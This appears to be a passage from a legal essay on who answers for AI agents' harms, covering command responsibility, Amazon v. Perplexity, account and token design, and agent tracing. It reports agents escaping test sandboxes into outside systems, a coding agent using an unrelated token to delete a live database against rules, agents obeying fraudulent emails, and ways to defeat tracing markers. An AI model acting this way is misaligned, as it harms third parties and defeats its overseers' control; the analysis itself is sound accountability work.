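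Knowing that agents sometimes make mistakes is too general to count as notice. In the *Blaškić* case, the tribunal's appeal judges held that awareness of any risk, however low, was not enough, and that the superior must have had information about actual offences. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) apply this to machines in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, arguing that knowing what a system could do is not notice of what it is doing. A vendor's standard warning that "the agent may produce errors" is therefore almost no basis for blaming the manager. Van den Wyngaert and Morrison make an exception for an established pattern of misconduct that the commander knows about. A manager who knows that the agent has twice changed a supplier's details because of an email is aware of more than a generic risk.

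A design can keep the manager ignorant by leaving these alerts out. Whether she is to blame depends on who left them out. Judges in one of the postwar Nuremberg trials held that a commander of occupied territory must demand adequate reports and cannot use his own failure to get them as a defence. If the manager switched the alerts off because they annoyed her, she is in the same position as that commander. If the vendor never built them, or IT sent them to a mailbox that nobody reads, the vendor or IT is at fault, unless she had reason to notice that she was receiving no alerts.

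A system that sends a superior four hundred alerts a day also treats her unfairly, because it creates a record that she "was informed" of every problem, including the one that mattered. Tribunals look at what information a superior had, and a count of the messages she received would overstate what she could have taken in.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) cites Fraser and Suzor's argument that coherent accountability requires the same entity to have both control and knowledge at the same time. If the vendor sees the anomalies but only the manager can stop the agent, the vendor can do no more than warn her, and she has no reason to stop it unless warned.

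### What did she do about it?

The clearest evidence that a superior failed to act is that earlier incidents led to no change. The Tokyo war crimes tribunal convicted Japan's foreign minister, Koki Hirota, partly because of his response to the massacre at Nanking. He received reports of the atrocities, raised them with the War Ministry and accepted its assurance that they would stop. Reports kept arriving for at least a month, but he never insisted that the cabinet act. His control over the army was doubtful, and a court today might not find that he had enough influence to be held responsible. But a manager makes the same mistake by forwarding each complaint about an agent to the vendor, accepting that the next release will fix it, and leaving the agent running while the same error recurs.

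What the manager must do depends on her powers. If she asked for a delay on changed bank details after the first wrong payment and the finance director refused to pay for it, the failure is his. If she could have paused supplier changes herself, her request was not enough. The *Bemba* conditions also help her if her remedy turns out to be defective. She is in a much better position if she commissioned a fix and had no sign that it failed than if she saw it fail and did nothing.

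A company cannot punish software the way an army punishes soldiers. The nearest equivalents are to revoke the agent's access, correct its configuration and report the incident to whoever can repair the product. Reporting matters even though it comes too late to prevent the harm. The ICTY noted that a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused that crime, and concluded that prosecutors need not prove causation as a separate element. Similarly, a manager who hides the first wrong payment is blameworthy even if the money was already gone.

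### A subordinate that cannot commit a crime

The main objection to the comparison is that command responsibility depends on someone else's guilt. When a soldier commits a war crime, his commander answers for not stopping it. An AI agent has no criminal intent, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out, so on a strict reading it commits no crime for a superior to answer for.

Scholars have argued for nearly twenty years about who is to blame when a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it later kills the wrong person, an example Sparrow published in 2007. Sceptics doubt that anyone can fairly be blamed. Rebecca Crootof responded by proposing "war torts", under which the state pays for serious harm even if no individual intended it. Malik and colleagues, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, agree that a state is responsible for what its military does, whoever or whatever carried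 out the attack. They think the personal guilt of commanders is a harder problem, because a commander authorises the weapon long before it strikes and can later deny knowing about the particular attack. A system acting at machine speed may also give no warning before it does harm. They conclude that command responsibility "deepens rather than resolves" the lack of accountability.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues against Sparrow that the commander in his example can deserve blame, because he chose whether to activate the weapon and so had control. Like the argument about the driver with epilepsy, this shows that he had a choice, but not that he could foresee what he was choosing. It also replaces responsibility for what others did with responsibility for the commander's own act of switching the weapon on, so it doesn't cover a manager who inherited a running agent from her predecessor.

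Other writers look for human control beyond the moment of activation. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) cites Ekelhof's finding that military control is spread over the whole targeting cycle, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view that an outcome must be traceable to a human who understood what the system could do. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the usual demand for "meaningful human control" with one for human command. It argues that it is paradoxical to build an autonomous system and then restrict it until a human can control it. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons already agree that any such system must operate under a responsible chain of human command. The same work notes that a system may act without communications and faster than its commander can intervene,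 which recreates Yamashita's difficulty by design.

A criminal charge against a general may fail if no subordinate committed a crime. The lack of a crime matters much less when a company is deciding whether to discipline a manager. A clerk who pays the wrong supplier by mistake has committed no crime either, but that doesn't excuse a negligent supervisor. In a separate opinion in *Bemba* (ICC, 2018), one judge based the commander's liability on endangerment. That idea applies more easily to AI agents, because a person can endanger others with a machine that has no intentions.

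A better reason for caution is that soldiers have duties of their own. A commander may generally rely on trained officers to obey the law and refuse a criminal order. The manager instead relies on software that may follow a fraudster's email as readily as her own policy. But she or her colleagues can often set in advance what the agent can do, far more exactly than a general can with a soldier. Because of both differences, her choices before deployment matter more than they would in a war crimes trial, and her reactions on the day matter less.

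### Civilian rules that need no guilty subordinate

Several civilian rules put similar duties on superiors without requiring that anyone below them meant harm. The strictest comes from *United States v. Park*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. He consulted the company's lawyer, who told him the local vice-president was dealing with it, but a later inspection found contamination again. A jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction because his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he had not done so. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he intended or knew of the violation, though he could have defended himself by showing that he was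 powerless to stop it.

This responsible corporate officer doctrine avoids the problem of machine intent, because the underlying offence requires no intent from anyone. If a food distributor had an agent schedule pest control and the agent skipped a warehouse, the responsible executive could be in Park's position. But the doctrine applies mainly to food, drug and similar public-welfare laws, and would not cover an ordinary mistaken payment.

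Company directors face a much more forgiving rule, named after *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case about a health-care company whose payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million. Directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Poor oversight without bad faith is not a breach. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a claim proceed against directors of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, generally within their own area of the business. The claim belongs to the company, and usually a shareholder sues on its behalf, so the unpaid supplier cannot bring it. The rule matters for agents mainly because a board that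 lets them handle essential work, and never arranges to hear about their failures, has no reporting system to cite in its defense.

Britain's Senior Managers Regime establishes in advance who will answer for a failure, which is close to Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands. Since 2016, each senior manager in a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities, and the regime now covers most of the financial sector. If a firm breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for the activity involved, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably have taken.

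In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the regime because he had not ensured that TSB obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. A bank manager who accepts a vendor's word that an agent is safe to connect to customers' accounts runs the same risk. If she had no power to test the agent or delay its launch, she can argue that there was no reasonable step she could have taken, but she will also have to explain why she accepted a statement that made her responsible for the agent.

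## Choosing where the agent runs

An agent can run on the user's computer, on the vendor's servers, or partly on both. The user may never notice which, but the choice can determine whom a court treats as having acted. In August 2026, a federal appeals court sided with the AI company Perplexity against Amazon, largely because Perplexity's shopping agent reached Amazon's website from the customer's machine rather than from Perplexity's machines.

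### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store. A browser normally sends each website a user-agent string, a short label that identifies the visiting software. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) says the core of the dispute is Perplexity's refusal to send a label revealing the Assistant, because Amazon could have used that label to block the agent. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Amazon instead blocked Comet by its digital fingerprint. Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, and Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter.

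Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. The CFAA is a criminal statute that also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal court in Northern California, granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026) reported that it barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store. Chesney thought the question was close, but found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised Perplexity, even if its customers had.

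The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and three of its judges vacated it on 4 August. Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the three judges had applied the wrong standard of review and that their decision could "occupy the field" because so little other case law exists, according to Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest bid and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

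### Which computer contacted Amazon

The appeals judges based their ruling on how Comet divides its work between machines. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe the process as the court understood it:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find an item on Amazon.com.
2. The browser, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
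3. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. Perplexity's servers send back an instruction on how to navigate the site.
5. The Assistant carries out that instruction in the browser, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers therefore influence what happens on Amazon's site but never connect to it. The court first established this, then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to get into Amazon's servers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. The Ninth Circuit held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

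The Assistant could not be the intruder either. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which covers people and companies, but the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". So the user was the one who had accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

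In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit had held a company liable for continuing to operate on Facebook through its users' accounts. But in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a lower court had refused to extend the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users' computers. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither developer's servers contacted the website. The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks this similarity was decisive.

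The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which a court reads an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. They worried that if Perplexity had broken the law, its users might have committed a crime by helping it.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address at checkout. Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had also compared it to an efficient human shopper. The court did not need to choose between the comparisons and did not do so, but anyone assigning blame more broadly would have to. An autofill feature copies what the user typed earlier, whereas Perplexity's servers determine what the Assistant should do next. Perplexity may have had a good deal of control over a harmful step even though, under the CFAA, it never entered the site.

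### The same agent in the vendor's cloud

Suppose another vendor sells the same service but runs the browser on its own servers. When the customer types a request into a phone app, one of those servers opens Amazon's site, logs in to the customer's account and places the order. The model, the request and the purchase could all be identical to Comet's. But the vendor's computer, rather than the customer's, contacts Amazon directly, so the vendor can't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity.

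*Power Ventures* then becomes a serious problem. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, says the case held that a platform may revoke an outside company's access even when users have voluntarily shared their logins, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorised access. A cloud vendor that received a letter like Amazon's and carried on would look much like Power Ventures. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate agents to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their agents visit.

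A cloud vendor would not necessarily lose under the ruling in *Power Ventures*. According to Ropes & Gray, the court focused mostly on authorisation and assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's servers. The vendor could challenge that assumption by arguing that its customer is still the one who enters the site, using a rented browser instead of one installed at home.

Courts have accepted a similar argument before. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, discusses two older cases in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. In *Cablevision*, which concerned a service that recorded television programmes for its customers, the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. In *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), ticket brokers seem to have operated RMG's buying software themselves, but Ticketmaster still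 won against RMG. Goldman's reading is that RMG had kept helping the brokers, for example by relaying their requests through network addresses associated with RMG. He infers that a software provider becomes the legally relevant actor at some point, but that nobody can yet say where that point is.

How closely the user directs the agent could matter too. The Ninth Circuit observed that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it needs the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. An agent that watches prices for six months and buys while its owner sleeps gets far less direction, even if it runs on the owner's laptop. Ropes & Gray expects that greater autonomy could change the analysis.

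The ruling is also harder to apply inside a company. If the invoice agent runs on an office server and logs in to a supplier's website each night, "the user" could mean the clerk who set the task or the company that employs her. The statute covers both, and the court had no reason to choose between them because Comet's users were shoppers acting for themselves. It makes more sense to treat the company as the user when it owns the server, chose the agent and benefits from its work. A clerk who runs a browser agent on her own laptop, under her own login, looks much more like the Comet user, even if her manager told her to use it.

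### What the court did not decide

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It ruled only on the meaning of "access" in the CFAA, as applied to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon.com on the evidence it had at the time. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). Wilson Sonsini says the claims that remain possible include interference with Amazon's property or business relationships and violation of the federal law against circumventing technical protections.

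Contract is probably the most practical way for a website owner to regulate access. According to a footnote in the opinion, Amazon remains free to do this through its terms of service for users. An earlier case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, suggests how much such terms can matter. The Ninth Circuit held that hiQ's collection of public profiles was not access "without authorization" under the CFAA. But the lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment for LinkedIn with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray.

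Even the CFAA question is not finally settled between Amazon and Perplexity. The judges canceled a preliminary order because they decided that Amazon was unlikely to succeed, and they returned the case to the lower court. Their decision also does not cover who must pay if the Assistant orders forty packs of printer paper instead of four, which depends on the contract and negligence rules that apply to agents generally, wherever the software runs.

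### Can a vendor move the blame by moving a connection?

The obvious criticism of the rule is that it lets a vendor shift legal risk to its customers through an engineering change they never see. Goldman asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if Perplexity is "off the hook", and whether Amazon could now sue them. The vendor still designs the agent and computes its steps, and it can usually pay damages more easily than a shopper can.

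The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity, argues in reply that users choose the task and operate the Assistant, and that Perplexity's instructions to it do not give the company enough control to count as access. On this view, the connection runs from the user's machine because the user is shopping. A different rule could also harm people who make useful tools. EFF says developers often ask it about the risk of CFAA claims, even when they only write software that helps others visit websites in new ways.

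That is a good answer for the decision to shop at Amazon, but a much weaker one for decisions the user had no part in. No customer asked Perplexity to leave out the identifying label or to release an update that got past Amazon's block. If those choices caused harm, Perplexity should answer for it, and the ruling still allows other claims that could make it do so.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and that the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. As far as the account shows, he chose the task but not the hacking. Even if he counts as the person who accessed the booking system, that does not show he meant to enter it without permission. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments likewise put much less blame on a user who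 had set only the goal.

Ordinary shoppers also face less risk than the criticism implies. *Van Buren* limits the offence of exceeding authorised access to people who enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, and Amazon's customers are allowed into their own accounts. A customer who breaks a rule against agents is more likely to lose the account than to be prosecuted. Business users face more risk, because a company that depends on a supplier's website could be shut out of it over a feature the agent's vendor designed.

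Amazon had argued that the Assistant made shopping on its site worse and so damaged its reputation. The appeals court found this harm too abstract, partly because customers who had chosen to use the Assistant would blame the Assistant for a bad experience. In the court's view, these customers were also the ones who had accessed the site.

### Evidence in three places

Running the agent in the user's browser has a practical cost, which is that no single party holds the whole record. Take the forty packs of printer paper. To find out whether the customer mistyped the quantity, the page was confusing or the model chose the wrong number, an investigator would need evidence from the customer's device, the customer's Amazon account and Perplexity's servers. If everyone kept their records, the evidence would probably lie as follows:

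| Fact to establish | Agent in the user's browser | Agent in the vendor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked for | User's device, vendor's servers | Vendor's servers |
| What the page showed | User's device, vendor's servers | Vendor's servers |
| What step the model proposed | Vendor's servers | Vendor's servers |
| Whether a person or the agent clicked | User's device | Vendor's servers |
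| What was ordered | User's account with the shop | User's account with the shop |

If the software does not identify the Assistant, the shop's records may show no difference between an order the Assistant placed and one the customer placed by hand. Amazon found a way to recognise Comet, but a small supplier with an online order form probably could not. A vendor that wants to be fair to its users should let its agent identify itself, although websites may then refuse to serve the agent.

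The user is in the worst position under this arrangement because they accessed the site, but the instruction that would clear them is on Perplexity's servers, and the screenshot may have disappeared from their laptop. Before signing a contract, a deployer can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to keep the instructions it sends and hand them over after an incident.

The cloud design keeps nearly all the evidence in one place, so an investigator can put the events in order without matching three clocks, and a user who wipes a laptop destroys very little. But the vendor, which may be at fault, controls that evidence, and the user's only independent record is an order confirmation. A company that gives employees a local agent can avoid some of the problems of both designs by running the agent on company-managed computers and keeping its own copy of what the agent saw and did.

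### When the agent leaves the place it was meant to stay

Developers also choose where to test an agent. They usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its actions away from real systems. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their sandbox and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that the models carried out about 17,000 actions in under two days. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing whose models were responsible.

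OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations, two of which had not noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told the environments were offline. Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the incidents it reviewed happened during evaluations with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use.

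In these cases, the developer had no customer to shift responsibility to. It had trained the model, set the task and run the test itself. If the Ninth Circuit is right that a tool cannot "access" a computer, a person or company must have done so, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) says the challenge is to work out which one. Here the developer is the only plausible candidate, but that doesn't prove a crime, because the CFAA requires intent.

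Many lawyers doubted that anyone had criminal intent. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) observes that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in the same way would certainly have committed a crime. But Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that there was no sign the companies had told their models to enter anyone else's network. Raj thought that even if an agent could be said to intend something, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

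Cohen and colleagues see a possible case based on recklessness. One part of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it switches off a capable model's safeguards, asks it to exploit software weaknesses and leaves it a route to the internet. They also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

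Recklessness describes the companies' conduct well, but in this provision it applies to the damage, and the access must still be intentional. Morris had released a program built to spread to other computers. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked that intent because they were trying, however badly, to keep their models inside a test.

Prosecutors may not bring charges. Tucker reported that the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation, and that its director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Civil claims are more promising because negligence requires no intent to break in. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to the owner of a tiger who leaves its cage unlocked. By 30 September, OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic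 Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their decision before weakening any safeguard, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. Such a record can help a company show that it was not reckless. It also shows investigators who approved the decision, so the company should make sure that whoever approves a test knows how the sandbox is connected and has the authority to stop the test.

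## Choosing whose account the agent uses

An agent must log in to a system to pay an invoice or change a supplier's bank details, and that system records its actions under the account it used. Investigators usually start from that record. If the invoice agent logs in to the bank as the clerk who started it and sends €40,000 to a fraudster, the bank's record will name her as the sender, and she will have to persuade people that she didn't make the payment.

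Companies make this choice often. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) report in *Who Governs the Machine?* that large organisations have more than 80 software identities, such as accounts and keys, for each human identity.

### What the bank's record would show

Suppose the agent changes the supplier's account number at 10:42. The company could have given the agent access in four ways, and each puts a different name in the bank's record.

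| What the agent logs in with | Who appears to have acted | Who is wrongly exposed | Who escapes notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | "accounts-payable" | The account's listed owner, or whoever was on shift | Whoever started the agent |
| The clerk's own login | The clerk | The clerk | The agent, and the people who built and configured it |
| An identity for each agent instance | "invoice-agent-07" | The agent's registered owner | The clerk who gave it the task |
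| A delegation token | "invoice-agent-07", acting for the clerk | The clerk, if readers assume she wanted this change | Anyone else who influenced the agent, such as the fraudster or the vendor |

The shared account is the least useful as evidence. If four clerks, two agents and an IT contractor all use it, the record can't show which of the seven made a change, and a manager has to rely on rotas and guesswork. A shared account also makes the problem hard to stop, because changing the password locks everybody out. A service account that only one agent uses is much better, since the record at least shows that software made the change.

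When the agent uses the clerk's own login, the record names her and looks complete, so nobody has an obvious reason to question it. She may be able to clear herself with other evidence, such as forty changes in one second or a connection from a data centre. A dishonest clerk can also exploit the ambiguity by making a change herself and blaming the agent. The agent also gets all of the clerk's permissions, which are probably more than the task needs.

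If each instance has its own identity, an investigator can tell which of twelve running copies made the change, and IT can shut that one off. Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend SPIFFE, an open standard that gives each running piece of software its own cryptographic identity. But the bank's record then doesn't name a person, so the company needs a register that links the agent to an owner, who may have had nothing to do with that morning's task.

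### How a delegation token works

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program gets a token, a string of text that it presents with each request. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, added a procedure called token exchange. For the invoice agent it would work like this:

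1. The clerk logs in, and the agent receives a token that represents her.
2. The agent sends this token to the company's authorisation server, together with a second token that represents the agent itself.
3. The server checks whether this agent may act for her. It can also narrow the permissions, for example by allowing payments but no changes to bank details.
4. The server issues a new token. Its subject field names the clerk, and its actor field, written `act`, names the agent.
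5. The agent presents the new token to the payment system, which can record both names.

The second token in step 2 is optional. Without it, the server can issue a token that names only the clerk, which the standard calls impersonation rather than delegation. The payment system then can't tell her from her agent. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise token exchange while its product leaves records that name only the user, so a deployer should ask to see a log entry before buying. Even if the token names both the clerk and the agent, a receiving system with room for only one user name per transaction will lose one of them.

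Even a complete delegation record proves only that the agent had permission to act for the clerk, not that she asked for this change. If the fraudster's email put the new account number into the agent's instructions, the token looks the same as if she had typed the number herself. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator also needs the record of instructions that Yao's scheme relies on.

American standards for agents are at an early stage. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, began a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents in 2026. Writing in April, they took this as a sign that authoritative standards were coming. Until such a standard exists, neither a deployer defending its choice of account nor an injured supplier arguing that the choice was careless can cite one.

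### The Post Office and its sub-postmasters

The British Post Office's Horizon system, which did not involve AI, shows how much damage an institution can do by trusting a record that implicates the wrong person. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most of those branches used it to balance their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office generally told the sub-postmaster to cover it. Their contract made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, and the Post Office treated unexplained shortfalls as losses of this kind. Many paid out of their savings or lost their branches. The Post Office also prosecuted hundreds of them itself, for offences such as theft and false accounting.

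A group of 555 claimants eventually sued the Post Office. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), the Post Office had called Horizon "robust" for many years, often in answer to sub-postmasters' complaints. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), the High Court judge, Fraser, found that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust. Bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts.

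He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. Some of the inserted entries could look as if somebody at the branch had made them. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that anyone could do this, but changed its position during the litigation.

Horizon also recorded in detail what happened under each branch's logins, but kept less information about Fujitsu's most privileged users. Logs for those users existed only from 2009, and until 2015 they showed when someone had logged on and off but not what they did in between. Fujitsu held fuller audit data about the branches, but sub-postmasters couldn't access it themselves, and Fraser found that the reports available to them were not enough to trace the cause of a shortfall.

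Bugs seem to have caused far more of the false shortfalls than remote access did. Remote access mattered because the case against a sub-postmaster often depended on the claim that nobody else could have altered the accounts. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. In 2007 a court ordered him to pay about £25,000, and he also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000.

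After the judgment established what the system could do, a public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, examined what people knew about it and how the people blamed were affected. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, Williams estimated that about 1,000 people had been convicted based on Horizon data. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the organisation continued to maintain that the system's data was always accurate. He also found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves as a result.

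If a vendor's support engineers can log in to a customer's agent and make corrections under the agent's account or a clerk's, the customer's records will attribute those corrections to the agent or the clerk. The customer can require the vendor to give each engineer a separate login and to log the engineers' actions in at least as much detail as those of the customer's staff.

### PocketOS and the token in the wrong file

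On 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) says the agent used a key to Amazon's cloud, but both companies directly involved say it used a token for Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data.

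The founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. A single request erased the live data and the backups stored with it in nine seconds, without a confirmation step.

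Crane blamed both of his suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but they didn't stop the agent, which also broke PocketOS's own written rules. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they were architectural: its tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, and its system deleted a volume on request without any further check. He also published what he called the agent's confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. This text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it's accurate.

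Railway put more weight on the token. Its employee Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed for a single workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He conceded that the token creation process hadn't made clear which kind to pick. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" in a statement quoted by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. He said it had been given a token with full permissions and had called an old part of the system that didn't delay deletions. Railway recovered the data within about half an hour of Cooper contacting Crane. ABC News, which published Leib's report, asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but printed no reply from either.

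The two accounts of the token disagree less than they seem to. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where the holder can act. He mentions limits on what the holder can do there only for the access Railway grants to outside apps. A token confined to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete its database, so Crane's complaint is still partly valid.

The tests of control and knowledge make Railway look more at fault than Cooper's phrase suggests. Its dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours, and it could have applied the same delay to requests from programs, which it did within days of the incident. Crane could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, but he says he didn't know what the token could do, and Railway's own account makes that believable. Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge without its account. Blaming the customer's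 permissions is a natural defence for any supplier, and Amazon used a version of it after an outage involving its coding agent, Kiro.

Railway's system could not detect that an agent was involved. Abdelwahab says it treated the request like one from a person's command line or an automated script. If Crane hadn't known what his agent was doing, the token would have led investigators back to him. Giving the agent a separate identity would not have been enough to prevent this, because the agent went beyond the access it had been given. The arrangements in the table produce a reliable record only if the agent can't find and use somebody else's credential.

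### Tracing an agent nobody recognises

Crane knew whose agent it was, but an outsider often doesn't. When Hugging Face announced an intrusion, it didn't know that the models responsible were OpenAI's. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the victim in such cases sees what the agent does but not the account behind it. The company that hosts the model has logs tied to an account, but can't tell which of its many sessions is doing the harm.

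Their method links the two by planting a marker. An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts something distinctive where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks each model host to search its logs from within a few moments of that time. If the operator isn't hiding, an odd reference code in a support message is enough. In the tests, a simple text search found every code the researchers put into a conversation or, during hacking exercises, into a server's responses. Some codes on web pages were lost when other software summarised the page before the model saw it.

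An operator who expects this can have a program reword everything before it reaches the model, which destroys the code. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers based on meaning. In a conversation, for instance, the investigator picks several traits at random from a list of 30, such as a mood or a habit of speech, and works them into the messages. The host then uses a classifier to look for sessions with enough of those traits. Each trait is ordinary, but the combination may be unusual. In the results below, the investigator planted five traits, and the host had to find three of them in conversations and four in other settings.

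| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting aimed at the listed traits | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The last column matters most to anyone who might be wrongly accused. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the search, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. A stricter rule, which planted nine traits and required six to match, cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79% of the marked conversations. The search therefore produces a list of suspects to investigate, which is how the researchers present it. They want hosts to accept requests only from authorised parties, keep a record of each request, and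 review a match before acting on it.

The figures for web pages and hacking exercises may also be too high. The marked examples there were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to work with, and the researchers didn't test the effect of length separately from the effect of the marking. The conversations were synthetic. The low figure for targeted rewriting in conversations means that a determined scammer who knew the list of traits would usually escape detection. But in a related test with nine traits, the rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which a scammer might need.

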